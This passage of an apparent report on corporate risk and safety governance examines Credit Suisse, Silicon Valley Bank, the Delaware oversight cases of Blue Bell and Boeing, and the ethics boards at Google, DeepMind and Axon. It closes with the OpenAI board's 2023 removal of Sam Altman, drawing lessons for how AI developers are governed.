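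Staff had this power but did not use it. A committee that reviewed the bank's riskiest clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no firm deadline for getting more margin. In early 2021 staff proposed a stricter method of calculating margin, but Archegos kept putting off the discussion. While staff waited, the bank paid Archegos $2.4bn between 11 and 19 March because Archegos's bets had risen in value, and Archegos defaulted the following week.

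Credit Suisse's chief risk officer sat on its executive board, which would have raised the bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. But staff did not tell the top executives or the board how large the problem was until the week of the collapse. A stronger reporting line from the chief risk officer to the directors would not have helped, because the officer had not been told either. Staff several levels lower knew about the breaches but did not want to upset a client.

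### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its deposits had grown rapidly in 2020 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8bn loss on the sale of some of these bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

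SVB had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although Regulation YY required a bank of its size to have one. The previous officer left the role in April, and a successor took over around the end of the year. The OCC's rule that the board must approve a risk officer's removal didn't apply, because SVB was not a national bank.

The vacancy alone is a poor explanation for the failure, because SVB bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers dealt with one breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds. Lehman's executives had instead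 raised their limit to fit the risk.

The review also found that the full board did not get adequate information from management and did not hold managers to account for the risks. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk. The board had the authority to demand better reports, change the pay scheme or order managers to hedge against rising interest rates.

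SVB's supervisors used their authority too slowly. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve accepted that its staff had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

SVB's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021, according to the company's annual statement to shareholders. Studies by Ellul and Yerramilli and by Aebi and colleagues treated frequent meetings as a sign of stronger oversight, but SVB's committee may have met more often because the bank was in trouble.

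The two failures call for different remedies. A rule can require a bank to fill an empty post, protect the person in it and give that person access to the board. Making people use the authority they already have is much harder to do by rule. One option is to set the response in advance, so that a breach of a limit automatically triggers a margin call or a halt unless someone senior signs an exception. Credit Suisse's staff could not then have kept the client's terms unchanged just by waiting, as they did.

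### How far banks resemble AI developers

An AI developer has much the same incentives as these banks, and its directors also depend on information from people who want to go ahead. After a worrying test result, a developer could do what SVB's managers did after a breach and change the test or its assumptions until the result is acceptable.

The findings on expertise may also apply to AI developers. A director who has built AI models will understand an evaluation better than a retired politician would, but may also be more comfortable with the technology and more convinced of its value. If that director is loyal mainly to shareholders, the extra knowledge could help them argue for release. No one has tested this at AI developers, and there are too few of them for a study like Ellul and Yerramilli's.

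The comparison with banks is weaker for measuring risk. Banks have decades of records on defaults, market crashes and failed institutions. Their models can still be badly wrong, as Lehman's stress tests were when they left out commercial property, but banks can check them against each new loss. An AI developer has no comparable record of pandemics started with a model's help, and hopes never to have one, so it has to estimate that risk from capability tests, expert judgment and smaller incidents.

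Banks also calculate capital ratios, which compare the money shareholders have at stake with the bank's risk-adjusted assets. This gives directors and regulators a common figure to debate. AI developers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Each one defines its own thresholds in its frontier safety framework, so "High" at one company may not mean the same as a similar level at another. Capital also absorbs a bank's losses, but no amount of it would let an AI developer undo a mass-casualty attack.

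Finally, large banks have permanent teams of government supervisors who can see confidential records and order changes. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow, but they had found many of the bank's problems and had the legal power to make it fix them. At an AI developer without such supervisors, the internal safety group has to do more of the work of finding problems and getting them fixed.

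The head of a safety group is more exposed than a bank's risk officer. Someone at Credit Suisse who wanted to confront Archegos could point to a limit and a figure that exceeded it. A safety lead who objects to a model may have only an uncertain judgment, which colleagues can dispute in good faith. Protection from dismissal and directors who can follow the argument therefore matter more in that job than in a bank.

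## The board's legal duty to monitor safety at Blue Bell and Boeing

Most industries have no equivalent of the bank rules on risk committees, so directors largely decide how to oversee safety. Delaware law sets a minimum through the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to pay attention to what it reports. Shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell and the aircraft maker Boeing relied on this duty when they sued directors over products that had killed people.

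### Two ways to breach the duty

In *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court traced how the duty developed (Holland, 2006). In 1963 the same court had held that directors who had no cause for suspicion did not need "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing by employees. The Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, read that ruling narrowly in 1996, when shareholders of Caremark, a health care company, sued its directors over illegal payments for patient referrals. The court wrote that directors must make sure the company has a reporting system that gives them accurate information in time to act on it.

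*Stone v. Ritter* adopted the Caremark standard in a case about AmSouth, an Alabama bank. Two fraudsters had used accounts at one of its branches to cheat more than 40 investors. The bank failed to report the suspicious activity on time and paid $50m in fines and penalties. A bureau of the US Treasury found that the bank's programme against money laundering "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The shareholders who sued the directors still lost, because the directors had put a compliance programme in place and received periodic reports on it.

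Directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. In either case, as Compliance Week explains, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Courts call this bad faith, and it is worse than even gross carelessness. A charter that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness can't protect them if they acted in bad faith.

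### Why shareholders rarely win

Shareholders bring these cases as derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or show that the directors could not consider the request impartially. They also need specific facts about the board's conduct before they can question witnesses or demand evidence in court. They get these facts mainly from company records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose.

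*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling on Blue Bell, lists cases that failed because the board had some kind of monitoring system. General Motors' directors won even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, because the board received reports on risk and the shareholders could argue only that the system should have been better. Directors also won at Citigroup, which had lost billions on subprime mortgages, and in a case where managers had deliberately hidden misconduct from the audit committee.

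Lehman's directors would have been hard to sue for breaching the duty to monitor. They had a risk committee and received regular figures, and the duty does not require directors to respond to them wisely. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) notes that even good-faith oversight will not always stop employees from breaking the law.

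### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell recalled all its products in April 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its ice cream. Three people died. The company closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

According to the shareholder's complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, management had received warnings for years, and inspectors had repeatedly found problems such as condensation dripping into cartons and dirty equipment. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the board's meetings in those two years do not mention listeria. They record only one discussion of food safety, in September 2014, when an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

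Blue Bell's board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials told the company about positive tests, but did not discuss the results. The company began a limited recall four days later. The directors heard about the recall at their next meeting but left the response to management. In late March, after a second recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and his staff.

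The lower court dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside auditors, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2019. It held that manuals and government inspections showed only what management was doing, and that general updates on operations, in which managers chose what to mention, were not a system for overseeing food safety.

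Strine treated several missing processes as decisive:

- The board had no committee responsible for food safety.
- It had no schedule for discussing food safety, such as every quarter or twice a year.
- Management had no obligation to send the board reports on food safety.

The minutes also showed that directors had received favourable information while the worrying reports stayed with management. Because Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream, the court called food safety "mission critical". It let the claim proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable. The court said it was judging only whether the board had tried to create a reporting system, not how well one worked.

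The case also shows that a nominally independent director may not be impartial. The lower court considered W.J. Rankin, Blue Bell's retired finance chief, independent. But the family of the chief executive, Paul Kruse, had hired and promoted Rankin over 28 years and led a campaign that put Rankin's name on a college building. The Supreme Court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse. In 2016 the board voted to remove Kruse as chairman, and he threatened to resign as chief executive. The directors voted again and let him keep both jobs, with only Rankin and one other director dissenting.

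### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery let most of the case proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the court accepted both kinds of claim. It found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no means of overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash and that it ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second.

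Boeing was much larger and more complex than Blue Bell, but its board oversight had similar gaps. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and had no rule about what managers had to report. Managers raised safety when they chose to, and employee complaints did not reach the board. After the first crash, according to the legal complaint, the directors relied on management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and put off their own investigation.

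Aircraft safety was "mission critical" at Boeing, as food safety was at Blue Bell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to monitor such risks and to document their monitoring in records that shareholders can request. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Boeing* that the Boeing ruling was one of several that exposed independent directors to personal liability after product-safety failures.

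The parties settled for $237.5m in November 2021, before trial. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to provide an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees who did certification work for the government.

### A safety committee and four missing bolts

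By then Boeing's board had already created the main thing the court found missing, a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, set up in 2019 to oversee how the company designed, built and maintained its aircraft. Its first chair, Edmund Giambastiani, was a retired admiral and former submarine commander. He had been on the board since 2009, so the committee began under a director who had served during the period the shareholders were suing over.

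On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for rivet repairs, but nobody made the record that company procedure required, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the panel after workers closed it. The investigators blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision.

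A board committee could not have spotted this particular mistake because the factory's own records did not show it. Directors could still have asked how often workers skipped such records and whether anyone checked. It is unclear from the public evidence how hard the committee pressed for those answers.

In February 2024, after about a year of work, a panel of outside experts reported on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in 2020 because of the two crashes. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures or were unsure how to report a concern, and some doubted that they could report one without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its certification staff to make it harder for managers to interfere with them, but managers could still affect those employees' pay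 and layoff ranking.

The panel reviewed Boeing's safety culture broadly, not only the work of one committee, so its review cannot show what Boeing would have been like without the committee. The new structure gave safety a regular place on the board's agenda, but after more than four years it had not made employees confident that they could safely report bad news to their superiors. It would also make another lawsuit harder, because shareholders who sued over the door plug could no longer argue that the board had no system for monitoring safety. They would have to show that directors had consciously ignored the information the system provided.

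### How far the duty should reach

Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* reports that courts have since applied the Blue Bell ruling's principles to a biopharmaceutical company that broke drug regulations and a car parts company that monitored its financial reporting poorly. Companies with more than one product can therefore face oversight claims too.

Scholars disagree about whether this development is good. Roy Shapira, in *A New Caremark Era* (2021), attributes the revival of these claims largely to shareholders' better access to internal documents, which lets them plead what a board did not discuss. Stephen Bainbridge, in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* (2022), regards the original doctrine as an error and opposes extending it to environmental and social risks. John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, in *Systemic Harms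 and Shareholder Value* (2014), argued for stronger liability at banks whose failure would damage the whole economy. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose far more from such a failure than its stake in the bank. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature limited most shareholder inspections to formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors receive. Shareholders can still use these to show that a board never discussed safety, as they did at Blue Bell, but they will find it harder to get the emails that reveal what managers knew.

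### Applying the duty to an AI developer

If a Delaware company earns nearly all its money from AI models and states in its frontier safety framework that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, a shareholder would have a strong argument that model safety is as central to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument would be weaker at a conglomerate that also sells advertising or office software, although Boeing had several businesses too.

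A harder question is whether directors can be liable when the developer has broken no law. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations, and the duty of oversight mainly concerns a company's compliance with the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to spy on its customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company but was reluctant to hold directors liable for a business risk when the company had broken no law. An AI developer's directors could defend themselves on the same ground if a model caused harm that no statute addressed. New laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks weaken that defence, because ignoring the framework can then be illegal.

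To meet the basic duty, the board could give a committee responsibility for model safety, discuss the subject on a fixed schedule and require management to report test results and serious incidents.

Directors can meet this duty and still judge badly. In the invented example, the developer's staff tested a model for two days with an outdated method and reported a 1% chance of disaster. If the directors read the report, asked questions and approved the release, they would almost certainly have met their duty of oversight, even if any specialist could have told them the test was worthless. Courts largely let directors decide how to design a reporting system. Judges are also badly placed to decide, years later and knowing the outcome, whether an evaluation was good enough. A stricter rule might deter competent people from serving on boards.

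The second kind of breach could matter more once a monitoring system exists. If the committee learned that the company was releasing models without tests required by both its framework and the law, directors who knowingly let this continue could be liable. They would be much less likely to be liable if they had considered the problem and chosen a remedy that proved too weak.

Executives can be liable as well. In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own area of responsibility. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, where shareholders argued that the head of human resources had a duty to address warning signs or report them to the chief executive and the board. A chief safety officer at an AI developer who hid a dangerous test result from the board could face a similar claim. But the duty does not stop the chief executive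 from dismissing an officer who reports such a result.

### Who could sue, and for what

People harmed by a model could sue for breach of the duty of oversight only if they owned shares in the developer, though they might sue the company under other laws. At a private developer, the shareholders are mostly founders, investors and employees, who stand to gain from a fast release and may not want a public dispute with the board.

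A derivative suit also concerns only the company's losses. In the earlier example of a harmful release, the $450bn in losses to other people would not count. The Blue Bell suit was about the shareholders' losses, which Strine called less consequential than the deaths. The shutdown had left the company so short of cash that it gave an investor the right to buy 42% of its shares.

If the developer is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors still owe the ordinary duty of oversight. In balancing profit and purpose, they must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A shareholder could argue that a company whose stated purpose is safe AI has even more reason to monitor safety. (OpenAI has a special rule on directors' duties, which comes up with its committees below.)

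Delaware's PBC statute gives outsiders no right to enforce that balance. Shareholders can sue over it only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. At a private developer worth $500bn, they would need $10bn of shares, so only a few large investors or a big group of employees could bring the case. Unless the charter provides otherwise, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith for directors with no conflict of interest, and the charter can protect them from damages.

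## Ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

Directors answer to shareholders, and the wider public has almost no way to enforce directors' duties. Some technology companies have brought in outsiders through an ethics board, a group that reviews or advises on the moral questions in a company's work. It is separate from the board of directors and has only the powers the company grants it. Google closed its ethics board within days, most members of Axon's resigned, and DeepMind never said who was on its ethics board.

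### Google's nine-day council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, the company's work on drones for the US Department of Defense. Google decided not to continue and wrote principles for its use of AI, as ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* recounts. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help Google apply the principles and to consider hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

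Google chose all eight members of its advisory council. Kent Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists them, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. Two others were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a start-up working on automation for the energy and defence industries, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Walker said members could help set the agenda, but he did not promise that Google would follow their advice or explain why it hadn't. Members who felt ignored could have complained in public or resigned.

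By 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). They objected most to James, whom they accused of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. Acquisti resigned in protest. Google ended the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

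Google's employees had no formal say over Maven or the council, but Google changed course both times after they protested. It needed their labour but could do without the council. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends that the first appointments often be left to a special committee with the time and expertise to vet candidates, because a mistake at that stage can cause the whole board to fail.

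### DeepMind's unnamed board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600m in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, reports that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Hodson's anonymous source said the agreement gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI means a program that could match or exceed humans at intellectual tasks generally. The source also said DeepMind had solid legal backing to keep control of this technology.

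If the source was right, the board had far more power than Google's council, because DeepMind might have been able to go to court if Google ignored the board. But that power covered only AGI, which did not yet exist, and someone would first have had to decide that a system qualified. A second source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. To that extent, the board protected DeepMind's managers from their new owner, but it did not subject DeepMind's own decisions to outside review. Neither company disclosed who appointed the members or what they advised.

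Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, set up an independent panel of outsiders to review the company's health business, which handled British patients' records. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the business, and the panel ended.

The founders also wanted more legal independence for the company as a whole. They argued that no single corporation should control such a powerful technology and proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofits use, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Another option was a partial spin-out, adds Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

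In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. It is unclear whether the 2014 agreement survived.

Hassabis had some leverage, since many of his researchers were more loyal to him than to Google and their results brought Google good publicity. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, was DeepMind's only shareholder, and DeepMind had lost £282m in 2017 alone. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to keep up with competitors, as reported by Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*. (The merged company's present safety councils come up later, with other developers.)

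### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board a more substantial role. Axon's directors appointed the first members. By 2022 the board had 12, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired the board, and his Policing Project supplied staff to do research and draft reports. The board published reports, and its operating principles required Axon to consult it on plans such as the drone. Axon did not have to follow the board's advice, and sometimes rejected it.

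The board had some success. Its first report, in 2019, concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes the reply of Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, who agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns". Axon left facial recognition out of its products. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

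The board then spent more than a year considering Axon's idea for a drone armed with a Taser. The company proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

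On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI surveillance would help activate them. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

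Nine of the 12 members resigned. Only eight people had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported the narrower version. In a joint statement, the nine condemned the surveillance, argued that the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, and accused Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them.

### Resignation as a sanction

On Sunday 5 June a member told Reuters that nine people were leaving, and Smith announced a pause later that day, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. Smith said he had wanted to start a conversation and regretted that members had left before Axon could address their questions, Fortune (2022) reported.

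The timing suggests that the resignations mattered, but Axon was also under pressure from a public outcry over the plan. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was among those who resigned, thanked both the board members and the people who had protested online.

In April 2023 Axon said that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had not shipped an armed drone by the time of its 2022–23 annual report.

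By resigning, the critics gave up their early view of Axon's plans, which they had valued highly because it let them warn legislators and the public about products still in development. Axon no longer had any commitment to consult the former members when they published a report on the drones in January 2023. The report called for safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any use of force.

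In September 2022 Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. The company describes the council as independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, and he may be right. In the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, Friedman asked Axon to disclose its evaluations so that others could check that claim. If he had still been chair of the ethics board, he could have asked for them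 privately before the trial began.

A threat to resign can work better than a resignation, because the company still has time to change its mind and keep its advisers. For the threat to work, enough members must support it and the company must worry about bad publicity. Members can threaten to resign more easily when they have little to lose. An Axon board member who attended both regular meetings in a year earned $15,000 plus travel expenses, whereas an employee who leaves an AI developer's safety team may give up a salary and valuable shares.

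### Five choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. An ethics board could advise the directors on strategy, review model releases, help assess risks, check whether the company's risk management works, interpret ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. A part-time group of professors might be able to interpret principles, but checking risk management takes specialist skill and many hours. A role in risk assessment can even do harm if employees test a model less carefully because they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

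An ethics board can be internal or external. Employees on an internal board can more easily learn what is going on, but management can disband the board, and its members may suffer for raising objections. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding, though the company could still break the contract and pay damages. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

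| | Google's council | DeepMind's board before 2021 | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | Never named, reportedly including the three founders | 12 | 22 |
| Who chose the first members | Google | Not public | Axon's directors | A formation committee |
| What became public | Nothing, though Google planned a summary | Nothing | Reports by the board | Its decisions |
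| Force of its decisions | Advice, with no promise of a reply | Reportedly legal control of any AGI | Advice, with a commitment to consult | Binding on individual content decisions |

Schuett and colleagues argue that a board is more independent if it chooses its own future members. They say a company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of their decisions. The OCC's standards protect a bank's chief risk officer in a similar way, but they let directors approve a dismissal for any reason.

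Procedural rules can weaken a board. If a decision needs the votes of nearly all members, a few absences can block it. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency that the company would prefer to handle alone.

An ethics board mainly needs money and information. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage. To avoid this, Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the Oversight Board, which has a budget of about $20m a year. Information is harder to secure, because a company can hold back a bad result or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members check management's claims with trusted employees, internal auditors and outside reviewers.

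They regard an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work that others should already be doing. The extra layer may be worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic, but a developer with no internal audit or risk committee would be relying on the ethics board as its main defence.

### The case for advisers without a veto

Executives may speak more freely to people who cannot block their plans. Axon showed its ethics board a controversial weapon more than a year before announcing it, and might not have done so if the board could have stopped the project. The board's members could also publish their views, so a company does not always need secrecy to be candid with its advisers, though it may share less if it expects public criticism.

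Advisory boards are also quick to create. Google could appoint eight experts to its council, and could close it, without a shareholder vote or a change to its certificate of incorporation.

Finally, an advisory board gives a company access to people who would not or could not become directors. A civil rights lawyer or a specialist in biological weapons might be willing to advise for a few days a year but not to take on legal responsibility for a whole company. Such advisers have no duty to put shareholders first, so they can give full weight to harm to people outside the company.

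Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, values ethical advice but thinks that "law needs to be a backstop", because a company can set ethics aside when money is at stake. Within a company, the board of directors is the nearest thing to a backstop. Schuett and colleagues recommend that an ethics board have a direct channel to the directors, ideally to their risk committee, which could then challenge management. Before the drone announcement, Friedman appealed to Smith, who had imagined a Taser drone stopping a shooting at a daycare centre in a 2019 book.

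## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, whereas Axon's advisers could only appeal to theirs or resign. The directors removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### A board with no duty to investors

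OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Delaware's ordinary conflict rules would not have required these restrictions.

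Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce OpenAI's mission but investors could not. Aprill and Chan Loui, who study nonprofit law, wrote that protecting OpenAI's charitable purposes would depend on how the directors exercised their duties.

Microsoft had the most money at stake. Its investment grew from $1bn to more than $13bn by 2024, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis, describes the board as answerable only to itself.

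By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman worked for OpenAI, as did its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three independent directors needed the support of Brockman or Sutskever.

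### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave her fullest public explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying. She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times. She later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board could not do its job without trust in the chief executive.

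Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered her in *The Economist*. They said the model behind ChatGPT had already been available for eight months and that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen (The Decoder, *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*). This is a fair defence of the release but a weaker defence of not telling the directors about it, because they could not ask questions about a product they had never heard of. OpenAI has said that Altman held the fund in name only and had no financial interest in it.

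Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious, and the best-documented examples concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that reviewed risky models and features before release. The journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that this joint body had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint body's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

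Another example came out under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, claimed that they had betrayed the company's nonprofit mission. Jurors watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no. In Hagey's account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati discovered the problem by checking with the company's top lawyer.

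Altman may have misremembered or misunderstood what the lawyers and the Deployment Safety Board had decided. Even an honest mistake would have had the same effect on the directors, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them whether a review had taken place. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, Toner would not have needed to ask for proof.

In October 2023 senior executives took complaints about Altman to the board. Toner said they described "psychological abuse" (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*). BGR reports that she and McCauley also wrote of leaders who had "grave concerns" and believed Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Sutskever sent memos to the three independent directors. One opened with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with "lying", according to Blaze Media's *Sam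 Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report* (2026), which cites an investigation by *The New Yorker*.

Sutskever told the 2026 trial that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). But in a deposition the year before, he had said that most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati. His evidence therefore overlapped heavily with her complaints, and the directors had fewer independent sources than accusers. Some of Altman's colleagues told *The New Yorker* that his critics simply wanted his job.

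Toner was also defending her own position. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) also reports her account. Removing her would have taken four votes, so Altman needed at least one independent director as well as his two colleagues.

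If Altman had succeeded, the three employees would have outnumbered the two remaining independent directors. The writer Gwern argued, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, that they could then have chosen new directors and made their majority permanent. This depended on Sutskever siding with Altman, which by then was unlikely. But it gave the independent directors a reason to act quickly that was unrelated to any particular model.

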